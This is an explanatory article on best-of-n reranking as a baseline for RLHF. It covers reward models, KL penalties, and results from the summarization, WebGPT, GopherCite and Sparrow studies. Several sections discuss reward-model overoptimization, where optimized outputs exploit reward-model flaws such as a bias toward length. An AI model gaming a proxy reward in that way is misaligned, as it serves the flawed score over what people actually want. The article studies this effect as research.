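# Best-of-n reranking as a baseline in preference-learning research

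## What is best-of-n reranking, and what does it serve as a baseline for?

Best-of-n reranking is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model generates n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The second model, called a reward model, is trained on human judgments to predict which answers people tend to prefer.

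Best-of-n reranking belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits language models to preferences that nobody can write down as a rule. Most RLHF systems use a reward model's scores to change the language model itself, in a training run that can take hundreds of GPU-days. Best-of-n skips that run, so researchers use it as a baseline for judging what the training adds. If the trained model's answers are no better than the best of sixteen samples from the original model, the training has not made good answers better, though it may have reduced the compute needed to produce them.

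### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as π(y|x). To produce an answer, a program randomly picks one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time according to the model's probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt therefore usually differ, and best-of-n depends on that variety.

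In the usual pipeline, developers first train a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then use it as the starting point for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They need SFT because a model that has only been pretrained on web text continues a text instead of answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continued with text about senators, executive orders and gambling law. In SFT, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

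Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective in imitation learning does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

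In the second stage, researchers collect comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such judgments. The InstructGPT team had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which is more efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The judgments are noisy, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

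In the third stage, developers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). They then need a rule that connects these numbers to human choices. The standard rule, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that people prefer one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

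Here y_w is the answer that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, that minimize the pairwise logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

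where D is the set of comparisons. A pair in which the preferred answer leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the preferred answer trails by two points, the pair adds about 2.13, so the heaviest pressure falls on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A score of 1.4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

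A reward model that fits its data well can still have systematic faults. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained, for example, was biased toward longer summaries. They had people improve summaries by editing them. When an edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version about three times in four, but the model scored it higher only about two times in three.

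### Two ways to use the reward model

With the reward model in hand, developers can optimize against it in either of two ways.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the language model. The algorithm in most of the early papers is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A training program takes a prompt, samples an answer from the current policy, has the reward model score the whole answer, and adjusts the weights so that answers which scored better than expected become more probable. An additional network, the value function, supplies the expectation. The program repeats this over many thousands of prompts. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, and that InstructGPT took over, the objective is

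$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where D now stands for a set of prompts, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the starting model. The InstructGPT paper also describes a variant with a further term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, because plain PPO had lowered its results on public language benchmarks.

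The second term in the brackets is a penalty on drift. Its average over the policy's own answers is β times the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the new policy and the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero for two identical policies. Suppose a starting model can give only two answers, each half of the time, and training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If training shifts them to 100% and 0%, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence measures how far the distribution has moved but not whether the move was an improvement.

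Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned, where its scores deserve some trust. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate: a small β lets the policy chase reward, a large one holds it near the starting model. (PPO also limits how far any single update can move the policy from its own previous version. That is a separate brake, there to keep training stable.)

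Best-of-n leaves the weights alone. For a prompt x, the program

1. draws n answers independently from the starting model,
2. has the reward model score each of them,
3. returns the one with the highest score.

In symbols:

$$y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x), \qquad y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r_\theta(x, y_i)$$

With n = 1, best-of-n reranking is the same as using the starting model. Besides n, the main setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so all n answers are identical and reranking has no effect. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with n of 4, 16 or 64. The extra computation comes at inference, since each answer that a user sees takes n generations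 and n scorings.

The best-of-n selection formula contains no β and no explicit penalty. The starting model limits the result because it generates every candidate. Researchers can calculate how far this selection moves the distribution using a formula that depends on n.

Best-of-n also gives the same result under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, which Stiennon and colleagues list among its advantages as a research tool. The scale of the scores does matter for PPO, because doubling every reward has the same effect on its objective as halving β. A comparison between two reward models under PPO can therefore depend on how each happens to spread its scores.

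### A small example

Suppose someone asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, and a program samples four answers. The reward scores and human ratings below are invented. Each human rating represents a large panel's average judgment on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Draw | Answer | Reward score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two correct sentences, little detail | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| B | Short and correct, explains how to tell when the soil is dry | 1.3 | 6.4 |
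| C | Long and correct, covers light, water and pruning, repeats itself | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| D | Advises watering three times a day | −0.8 | 2.3 |

Best-of-4 returns C, but the panel would have picked B. The reward model ranks the two best answers above the two worst, but a modest bias toward length was enough to reverse the order of the top two. It scores C 0.6 points above B, which corresponds to predicting that 65% of people would prefer C.

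C is still a good choice. It is rated 5.8, while a random draw from these four would average 4.9. A perfect judge's pick would have been rated 6.4, so the reward model achieved 0.9 of the possible 1.5-point gain. With n = 2, the program would have compared only A and B and returned B, the panel's favorite. More samples raise the expected reward score, but they also give the reward model's mistakes more chances to decide the outcome.

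The same flaw would affect PPO through its weight updates. If answers like C keep earning high rewards across thousands of prompts, the updates make long, repetitive answers more likely in general, so they appear even in single samples without reranking.

### What the baseline holds fixed

A baseline is a simpler method that a new method should beat. The obvious baseline for reinforcement learning is the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compared its PPO models with the supervised model, with GPT-3 both plain and carefully prompted, and with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public instruction datasets. None of these baselines used the reward model to choose among answers to a prompt. When PPO beats them, there are therefore two possible explanations. The human comparisons may contain information that any sensible use of the reward model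 would exploit, or reinforcement learning may be an especially good way to exploit it.

Best-of-n helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the optimizer, because it uses the same starting model and reward model as PPO and changes only the optimizer. Suppose judges prefer PPO's answers to the starting model's 65% of the time, and best-of-16 with the same reward model also reaches 65%. In that case, reinforcement learning has shown no advantage over selecting from 16 samples. The gap between the starting model and best-of-n estimates how much selection by the reward model improves the answers. Any difference between best-of-n and PPO, in either direction, reflects the change of optimizer.

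Two OpenAI projects used both PPO and best-of-n in their experiments. Nakano and colleagues ran the two methods against the same reward model and compared both with the supervised model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used each method to raise the score from an imperfect "proxy" reward model, while a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. In the *Rejection Sampling* chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that best-of-n is often used as a baseline for RLHF training methods. He cautions that comparing it with PPO is valid only "in some contexts", because best-of-n is a sampling method that leaves the underlying model unchanged.

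Best-of-n reranking is a less clean baseline for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To compare the two, a researcher has to first train a reward model on the same pairs, so the systems differ in more than the optimization method.

The usual yardstick in all these comparisons is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. In the notation that Liu and colleagues use for two policies,

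$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Ties usually count as half a win, as they did in WebGPT, so two equally good systems score 50%. In the basil example, suppose the panel's ratings decide each comparison and the opponent is drawn at random from the same four answers. Answer C beats A and D, loses to B and ties with itself, so it scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

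A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. The largest WebGPT system won 56% of comparisons with answers by the project's human demonstrators and 69% of comparisons with the top-voted answers on Reddit, though the two evaluations also used different judges and instructions. Researchers can also measure two systems against a common opponent. Stiennon and colleagues reported that people preferred a small PPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

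### The name "rejection sampling"

Older papers often call the method rejection sampling. Nakano and colleagues call one of their four training methods "rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and Gao and colleagues treat best-of-n, rejection sampling and reranking as synonyms. "Rejection sampling" also has two other meanings, and readers who confuse them will misread results.

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and accepts or rejects each draw. In the textbook version, the acceptance probabilities are chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly, and the number of draws before an acceptance varies. Best-of-n instead takes a fixed number of draws and always returns the highest-ranked one.

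The other meaning of rejection sampling is a training method. Lambert describes generating several answers to each of many prompts, scoring them with a reward model, and fine-tuning the starting model on the best ones. He calls best-of-n a "close relative" that omits the fine-tuning. A developer building a training set can keep either the top answer to each prompt or the top answers overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, taking the five best overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. Best-of-n at inference has to select an answer to every prompt, because every user needs a reply. Lambert's list of works that use rejection sampling mixes the two meanings, since it includes WebGPT, which did no fine-tuning on the selected answers.

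In a comparison with PPO, a model fine-tuned on the winning answers from best-of-n counts as a trained system rather than a reranking baseline, because it has new weights and produces one sample per prompt, just as a PPO model does. "Distilling best-of-n" is a more exact name for this procedure, which is a rival to reinforcement learning and requires its own training.

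## How did best-of-n enter research on learning from human feedback?

Machine translation researchers were reranking lists of candidates well before 2020. *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) describes a baseline system that produces a list of its n highest-scoring translations of a sentence, called an n-best list, and a second model that reorders the list and returns the new top entry. Och, Gildea and colleagues chose this arrangement in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* because it let them try many new scoring features without rewriting the search algorithm for each one.

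A dialogue experiment came closer to later comparisons of reranking and training. Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, asked annotators yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies, such as whether a reply was on topic, and trained evaluator models on the answers. They then used the evaluators both to rerank 15 candidate replies from an unchanged dialogue model and to fine-tune the model itself. Annotators rated engagement on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the original model an average of 1.80, the fine-tuned model 1.87, the reranked model 2.16, and the combination of both methods 2.31. The two methods had somewhat different targets, because Yi and colleagues trained the reranker to order candidates by BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference reply, while fine-tuning raised the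 evaluators' scores directly.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n in what is now its usual form, drawing random samples from a language model and choosing the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human comparisons. An appendix introduces the method as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", but they used it mainly to test metrics.

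### Testing a metric by optimizing it

The metric they most wanted to test was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which summarization researchers commonly used to evaluate their models. The measures in *ROUGE* (2004) count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. The simplest recall score is the share of words in a human-written summary that also appear in the machine's summary.

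Counting shared words can rank a wrong summary above an accurate one. In an invented example, the reference summary is "I forgot to send my boss my schedule". The summary "My boss forgot to send my schedule" contains seven of the reference's eight words, for a recall of 0.88, but is wrong about who forgot. "Didn't give my manager the rota" is accurate but shares only the word "my", for a recall of 0.13. Reward models can do much better at detecting swapped roles. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, their 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) reward model scored the original above the altered version about 93% of the time, and the 6.7B one about 97%.

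Researchers can check a metric by counting how often it prefers the same summary in a pair as a human labeler does. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those harder pairs.

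Agreement rates show how a metric behaves on existing summaries, but not what happens when a program searches for high scores. Och and colleagues had already encountered this problem in translation. They picked translations from lists of 1,000 candidates, choosing those with the best BLEU scores against a set of human references. The selected translations reached 113% of the score of human translations, compared with 79% for the system's ordinary output. Yet the researchers themselves said that systems of that period often made obvious errors. When they scored selections against references not used to choose them, the figure dropped to 88.5%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent gain had come from fitting particular references.

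Stiennon and colleagues put people at the end of the test instead of more references. They argue that a natural way to evaluate a metric is to optimize against it and ask whether humans like the result. Their procedure was to

1. sample N summaries of a Reddit post from the 1.3B supervised model, at a temperature of 0.7,
2. score all of them with one metric and keep the top one,
3. have human labelers judge the quality of the selected summaries,
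4. repeat with larger N, up to 2,048, and with each of the other metrics.

They ran this on ROUGE and three reward models: the final 1.3B and 6.7B models, and an earlier 1.3B model trained on about three quarters as much data.

They give two reasons for using best-of-n: it is simple, and monotonic (order-preserving) transformations of the score do not affect it. The second reason matters when comparing ROUGE, which ranges from 0 to 1, with reward models, whose scores are unbounded. Optimizing both with PPO would require choosing a KL coefficient β for each and then arguing that the two settings were equally strong. With best-of-n, picking the top-ranked of 64 samples applies the same amount of selection under either metric.

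Stiennon and colleagues also call best-of-n "inefficient". At the largest n they tested, they generated 2,048 summaries to keep one, which is tolerable in an experiment on a limited set of posts. By comparison, training their 6.7B model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

Sampling temperature put best-of-n at a slight disadvantage. For their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature zero because it produced better single summaries. Best-of-n needs varied candidates, and at temperature 0.7 these were individually somewhat worse than the supervised model's output at temperature zero. Part of the gain from selection therefore went to offsetting this loss in quality.

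As N grew, human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level for summaries selected by ROUGE than for those selected by any of the reward models. The data also suggested that quality fell much faster after the peak with ROUGE.

The result is more striking because ROUGE compares each candidate with a human-written summary of the same post, while the reward models scored candidates from the post alone. But these reference summaries were written by ordinary Reddit users about their own posts, and labelers often liked them less than the output of the models trained on human feedback. A summary with a perfect ROUGE score reproduces the reference or contains all of it, so ROUGE is little help in choosing among candidates that are already better than the reference. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ROUGE as a target on this dataset, but weaker evidence about tasks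 where the references are excellent.

### Supplying summaries for labelers to compare

Best-of-n also helped with data collection. Stiennon and colleagues collected their comparisons in rounds, training a new reward model on all the data so far and then sampling new summaries for labelers to judge. Best-of-n, which they describe as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", let them use each new reward model immediately to select summaries somewhat better than the supervised model's.

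Their records of the training data show that best-of-n summaries were added before PPO summaries. The first reward model learned only from reference summaries and supervised samples. The data for the second included best-of-8 summaries chosen by the first, and PPO summaries appeared only in the data for the third. In the data for the final reward model, which guided the final PPO runs, about 11,900 of some 64,700 comparisons (18%) had a best-of-n summary on at least one side.

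### The first comparison with PPO

In an appendix on the ROUGE test, Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers judged summaries from best-of-n and PPO to be of similar quality when the two methods had the same average reward. Researchers can match the rewards by adjusting N and β, since raising N increases the average reward for best-of-n and lowering β increases it for PPO. Theirs appears to be the first report of human judges rating the two methods similarly.

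The evidence is also very thin. The finding takes up one sentence, which ends with "not shown" and includes no win rates, number of judgments, or values of N or β. A reader cannot tell whether "similar" means within one percentage point or within eight, or whether the match held across the whole range of rewards.

The next sentence in the appendix concerns distance. At equal reward, the PPO policy had moved farther from the supervised model than best-of-n had, as measured by KL divergence. For PPO, researchers have to estimate the divergence from samples. For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues calculated it with a formula that they print in a footnote without deriving it:

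$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 8 it gives 1.2 nats, and for n = 512 it gives 5.2.

The lists of policies and training data elsewhere in the appendices contain some of the information needed to compare best-of-n with PPO. In three cases, labelers directly compared summaries from the two methods when both used the same 1.3B supervised model and the same earlier 1.3B reward model.

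| Best-of-n policy | KL from supervised model (nats) | PPO policy | KL from supervised model (nats) | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 8 | 1.2 | β = 0.10 | 3.8 | 752 |
| n = 64 | 3.2 | β = 0.07 | 9.4 | 218 |
| n = 512 | 5.2 | β = 0.05 | 19.0 | 216 |

In every row, PPO had moved at least about three times as far as best-of-n. The pairs run from weak to strong optimization for both methods. This looks like an attempt to match their rewards, but Stiennon and colleagues do not explain the pairing or link it to the sentence about similar quality. If that sentence was based on these comparisons, the evidence could not have been very precise. A win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of almost 7 percentage points either way with 216 independent judgments, and 3.6 points with 752. Differences of that size would matter to anyone choosing between the two methods. The team released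 its comparison data, so the judgments are public.

Taken at face value, the finding means that a given average reward corresponded to about the same human-judged quality whichever optimizer produced it. Labelers noticed neither benefit nor harm from the additional distance PPO moved from the starting model. This does not show that the methods are equally good in general. Because the comparison holds reward fixed, it leaves out cases where PPO reaches a reward that best-of-n could match only with an impractically large n. It also ignores the compute each method needs to reach a given reward.

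### A separate experiment on overoptimizing with PPO

The paper's best-known graph about overoptimization comes from a different experiment. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of PPO policies against an earlier reward model, varying β to control the strength of optimization, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased further, human preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually policies with higher predicted preference produced worse summaries.

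Neither that graph, which covers PPO, nor the ROUGE test, which used best-of-n, compares the two methods directly. Together they therefore don't establish that reward models stay reliable under best-of-n but fail under PPO, although both experiments seem to have used the same reward model. The PPO experiment used the project's third-round 1.3B model, whose training set was about 73% the size of the final one, and this fits the description of the earlier model in the ROUGE test.

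However, the two experiments covered very different ranges. One PPO policy was 250 nats from the supervised model, while best-of-2048 is only 6.6 nats away by the footnote's formula. The ROUGE test therefore optimized against the reward models far less, which may be the only reason the decline was milder under best-of-n.

The paper's best-known comparison also omits best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues compared their PPO models with supervised models, pretrained-only models, and the human reference summaries. They discuss at length why they left out another baseline, a supervised model trained on as many hours of labeler time as the human preference comparisons had taken, which they judged too expensive to build. A best-of-n baseline would have cost much less, since they already had the samples and the reward models. People preferred the 1.3B PPO model's summaries to the references 61% of the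 time, and that model had moved 18 nats from its starting point. The remark about similar quality doesn't settle whether best-of-n could have reached the same reward at any practical n.

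## Why did best-of-n beat PPO in WebGPT, and did the result repeat?

WebGPT was the clearest early win for best-of-n over reinforcement learning. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues optimized answers against the same reward model using best-of-n and PPO, then had people compare each method's answers with those of the unoptimized starting model. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the PPO answers 58% of the time.

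### The browsing task and the comparison

Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One of the questions is why people decided that certain words are bad and shouldn't be used in social settings. The answers are a paragraph or longer.

The model researched each question in a text-only web browser. At every step, a program showed it a written summary of the question, the current page and its past actions. The model replied with a command, such as to run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When the browsing ended, the model was given the question and its collected quotes, and it wrote an answer that cited them. Each answer could take up to 100 browsing actions, and best-of-64 compared answers from 64 separate browsing sessions.

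People supplied two kinds of data. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with the same browser, which took around 15 minutes each. They also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, at around 10 minutes each. The researchers used these data in four methods:

1. Behavior cloning (BC) trained GPT-3 to imitate the commands and answers in the demonstrations. This is the project's version of supervised fine-tuning.
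2. Reward modeling started from a copy of the cloned model and used about 16,000 of the comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the cloned model with PPO against the reward model, with a KL penalty.
4. Best-of-n reranked samples from either the cloned model or the PPO model.

The win rates of 68% and 58% are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. Nakano and colleagues also applied best-of-n to samples from the PPO model, but this was little better than applying it to the cloned model, so they left PPO out of their main evaluations.

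They do not report a direct contest between best-of-64 and PPO, but the two win rates allow an estimate. Under the logistic model that the reward model itself uses, each win rate corresponds to odds, and dividing one by the other cancels out the common opponent:

$$\frac{0.68/0.32}{0.58/0.42} \approx 1.54, \qquad \frac{1.54}{1+1.54} \approx 0.61$$

Best-of-64 would therefore beat PPO about 61% of the time. This figure is an inference, and it is sensitive to errors in the two rates used to calculate it. It would be 54% if the true rates were 65% and 61%, and 67% if they were 71% and 55%.

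The logistic model may also be wrong about how preferences combine. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, warn that human preferences may not fit on a single scale. If they don't, the gap between systems A and B and the gap between B and C need not add up to the gap between A and C, even when the first two are measured well.

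### Testing the explanations

Nakano and colleagues suggested four possible reasons why best-of-n beat PPO, but did not run experiments to separate them. Later work and some of their other findings help show how much each reason could explain.

One reason is that best-of-64 uses more computation per answer. With one sample each, the PPO model beat the cloned model, and when both used best-of-n, they were about level. PPO fell behind only when it had one attempt and the cloned model had many, as one would expect if the extra attempts were responsible. But the extra computation doesn't explain why PPO added so little when both models used best-of-n. A model that gives better single answers should also give better best-of-n answers, unless something else about its samples has deteriorated.

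Another plausible reason is hindsight. The web is unpredictable, so a model choosing a search query can't know whether the results will be useful. A PPO model has to commit to one path, while best-of-n can try many and keep the answer from whichever turned out well. But hindsight probably explains only part of the gain. While designing their PPO training, Nakano and colleagues noticed that the answer-writing stage explained slightly more of the variation in reward scores than the browsing stage did. Reranking could therefore have gained a good deal from better writing alone. A cleaner test would fix the quotes and rerank only the written answers, but Nakano and colleagues report no such experiment.

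The best-supported explanation is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, so its training data included fewer answers like those PPO produces. PPO also moved farther from the starting model. The 175B run stopped at a KL divergence of about 12 nats, compared with 3.2 nats for best-of-64 by the formula Stiennon and colleagues used. Scores from a "validation" reward model, trained on a separate set of comparisons, predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64, but Nakano and colleagues call this model a good predictor only in the absence of reinforcement learning against a reward model.

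An experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests the same. They trained two PPO models with identical settings and about 44,000 preference comparisons each. One model's comparisons involved only answers from the starting model, while the other's came in equal parts from the starting model, best-of-n, and earlier PPO models. People clearly preferred the model trained with the mixture. PPO evidently benefits when the reward model has learned from stronger answers. But because the mixture added best-of-n and PPO answers together, the experiment can't show that a lack of PPO answers in particular held PPO back in WebGPT.

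The last of the four reasons is that PPO needs tuning. Nakano and colleagues list 14 settings for their PPO runs, and a single training iteration took several hours. Human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so they used them sparingly, testing only a couple of stopping points for the 175B model. Better settings might have raised the 58%, but the published results don't show by how much. Best-of-n also benefited from some tuning, since the researchers used human evaluations to choose its sampling temperature.

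### Lost variety and an undertuned baseline

Nakano and colleagues make two further points that matter for anyone running a similar comparison.

PPO lowers the policy's entropy, so its answers to the same question become more alike and reranking has less variety to choose from. This is probably part of why combining the two methods helped so little. Both methods also optimize the same reward model, so combining them further exploits the same errors in that model. Nakano and colleagues suggest changing the reinforcement learning objective so that it rewards the best of several samples instead of each sample separately.

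WebGPT also reports that tuning the cloned model's number of training epochs and sampling temperature was enough to close much of the gap originally seen between it and PPO. The reported 58% reflects the gap that remained. Against a poorly tuned baseline, PPO would have looked much more useful than it was.

Temperature probably matters here because reinforcement learning has an effect similar to lowering it. Bai and colleagues found, for example, that their PPO models behaved much like the starting model sampled at a temperature of about 0.6 on a test of gender bias. A researcher who compares PPO with a starting model sampled at too high a temperature may therefore credit reinforcement learning with a gain that simply lowering the temperature would produce.

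### Estimating best-of-n without wasting samples

Studying how quality changes with n requires the average result of best-of-n for many values of n. The obvious method is to repeatedly sample n answers, pick the winner, and record its quality. With n = 64, each data point takes 64 answers, and the points for n = 16 need fresh samples.

In an appendix, Nakano and colleagues give an estimator that reuses the same samples for every n. For each question, a program

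1. samples N answers, where N is at least as large as the largest n of interest,
2. sorts them by the reward score used for selection, from lowest (position 1) to highest (position N),
3. takes a weighted average of their quality according to a separate measure.

Nakano and colleagues used the validation reward model as the separate measure. The weights come from counting. Imagine drawing every possible group of n answers from the N and running best-of-n on each group. The answer at position i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Dividing the number of such groups by the total number of groups gives its weight, w_i, and the estimate is the weighted sum:

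$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}, \qquad \text{estimate} = w_n q_n + w_{n+1} q_{n+1} + \dots + w_N q_N$$

Here q_i is the separate measure's score for the answer at position i.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. Ranked from lowest to highest score, the four answers win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The four basil answers from the first section illustrate the result. Their order by reward score is D, A, B, C, and their invented human ratings can serve as the separate measure of quality.

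| n | Weight on D (rated 2.3) | Weight on A (5.1) | Weight on B (6.4) | Weight on C (5.8) | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 5.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.80 |

Four samples produce a whole curve. It rises and then dips, because larger groups are more likely to contain the overrated answer C.

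The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average over repeated draws. It can also need far fewer answers than splitting them into separate groups would. With 64 answers, a researcher could form only four separate groups of 16, while the formula averages over all of the roughly 490 trillion possible groups. Those groups overlap heavily, so the estimate is much less precise than one from the same number of independent trials. The advantage disappears as n approaches N, because with n = N there is only one group and the estimate depends entirely on its winner. Nakano and colleagues therefore average the estimates over many questions.

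The estimate is unbiased, but it still reflects any faults in the separate measure. If the validation reward model shares an error with the reward model used for selection, it will give too high a score to answers that exploit the error. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make their own estimates too optimistic at sufficiently large n.

### GopherCite and Sparrow

In 2022, two DeepMind projects tested reranking and reinforcement learning separately and together. Both used advantage actor-critic (A2C) instead of PPO. A2C is much like PPO but doesn't limit the size of each update, so the results are evidence about reinforcement learning in general more than about PPO itself.

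*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers a question and supports the answer with an exact quote from a web page. A program sends the question to Google Search and shows GopherCite the resulting pages, normally one page per sample when reranking, whereas WebGPT did its own browsing. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons.

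Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it. The test used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of mostly short factual questions, and 121 from ELI5.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot based on a 70-billion-parameter model. Sparrow was meant to answer well and follow 23 rules, including bans on making threats and offering financial advice. Its developers trained one reward model on people's preferences and another to predict rule violations. The system generated four replies without searching and four based on search results, then reranked all eight and returned the one with the best combined score. Reranking therefore also determined whether the user saw any evidence.

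The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. For Sparrow, the percentage covers only turns that called for facts and where the system provided evidence. The number of candidates is in parentheses.

| System | GopherCite, Natural Questions | GopherCite, ELI5 | Sparrow, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50.4 (1) | 36.4 (1) | 57 (1) |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.9 (1) | 46.3 (1) | 68 (2) |
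| Supervised model, reranked | 80.0 (64) | 57.9 (64) | 76 (8) |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (64) | 66.9 (16) | 78 (8) |

WebGPT's main result repeated in all three columns. Reranking the supervised model beat reinforcement learning without heavy reranking by 19 percentage points on Natural Questions, 12 on ELI5 and 8 in Sparrow's dialogues. GopherCite's gain also shows that reranking can be useful without a long browsing session, although it could still benefit from choosing the search result in hindsight.

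Menick and colleagues' supervised model also suited reranking because they had stopped its fine-tuning after only 60 steps, partly to preserve the variety of its output.

### Does reinforcement learning help once reranking is in place?

The evidence that the result repeated is mixed. Menick and colleagues write that the supervised model outperforms the reinforcement learning model when both use reranking, and cite WebGPT as a precedent. Their Natural Questions results fit that statement, but on ELI5 the reinforcement learning model did better at every number of candidates they tried.

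Both differences are small in absolute terms. The supervised model leads by about six questions out of 115 on Natural Questions and trails by about 11 out of 121 on ELI5. Each score has a 90% margin of error of 6 to 7 percentage points, so the intervals overlap on both datasets.

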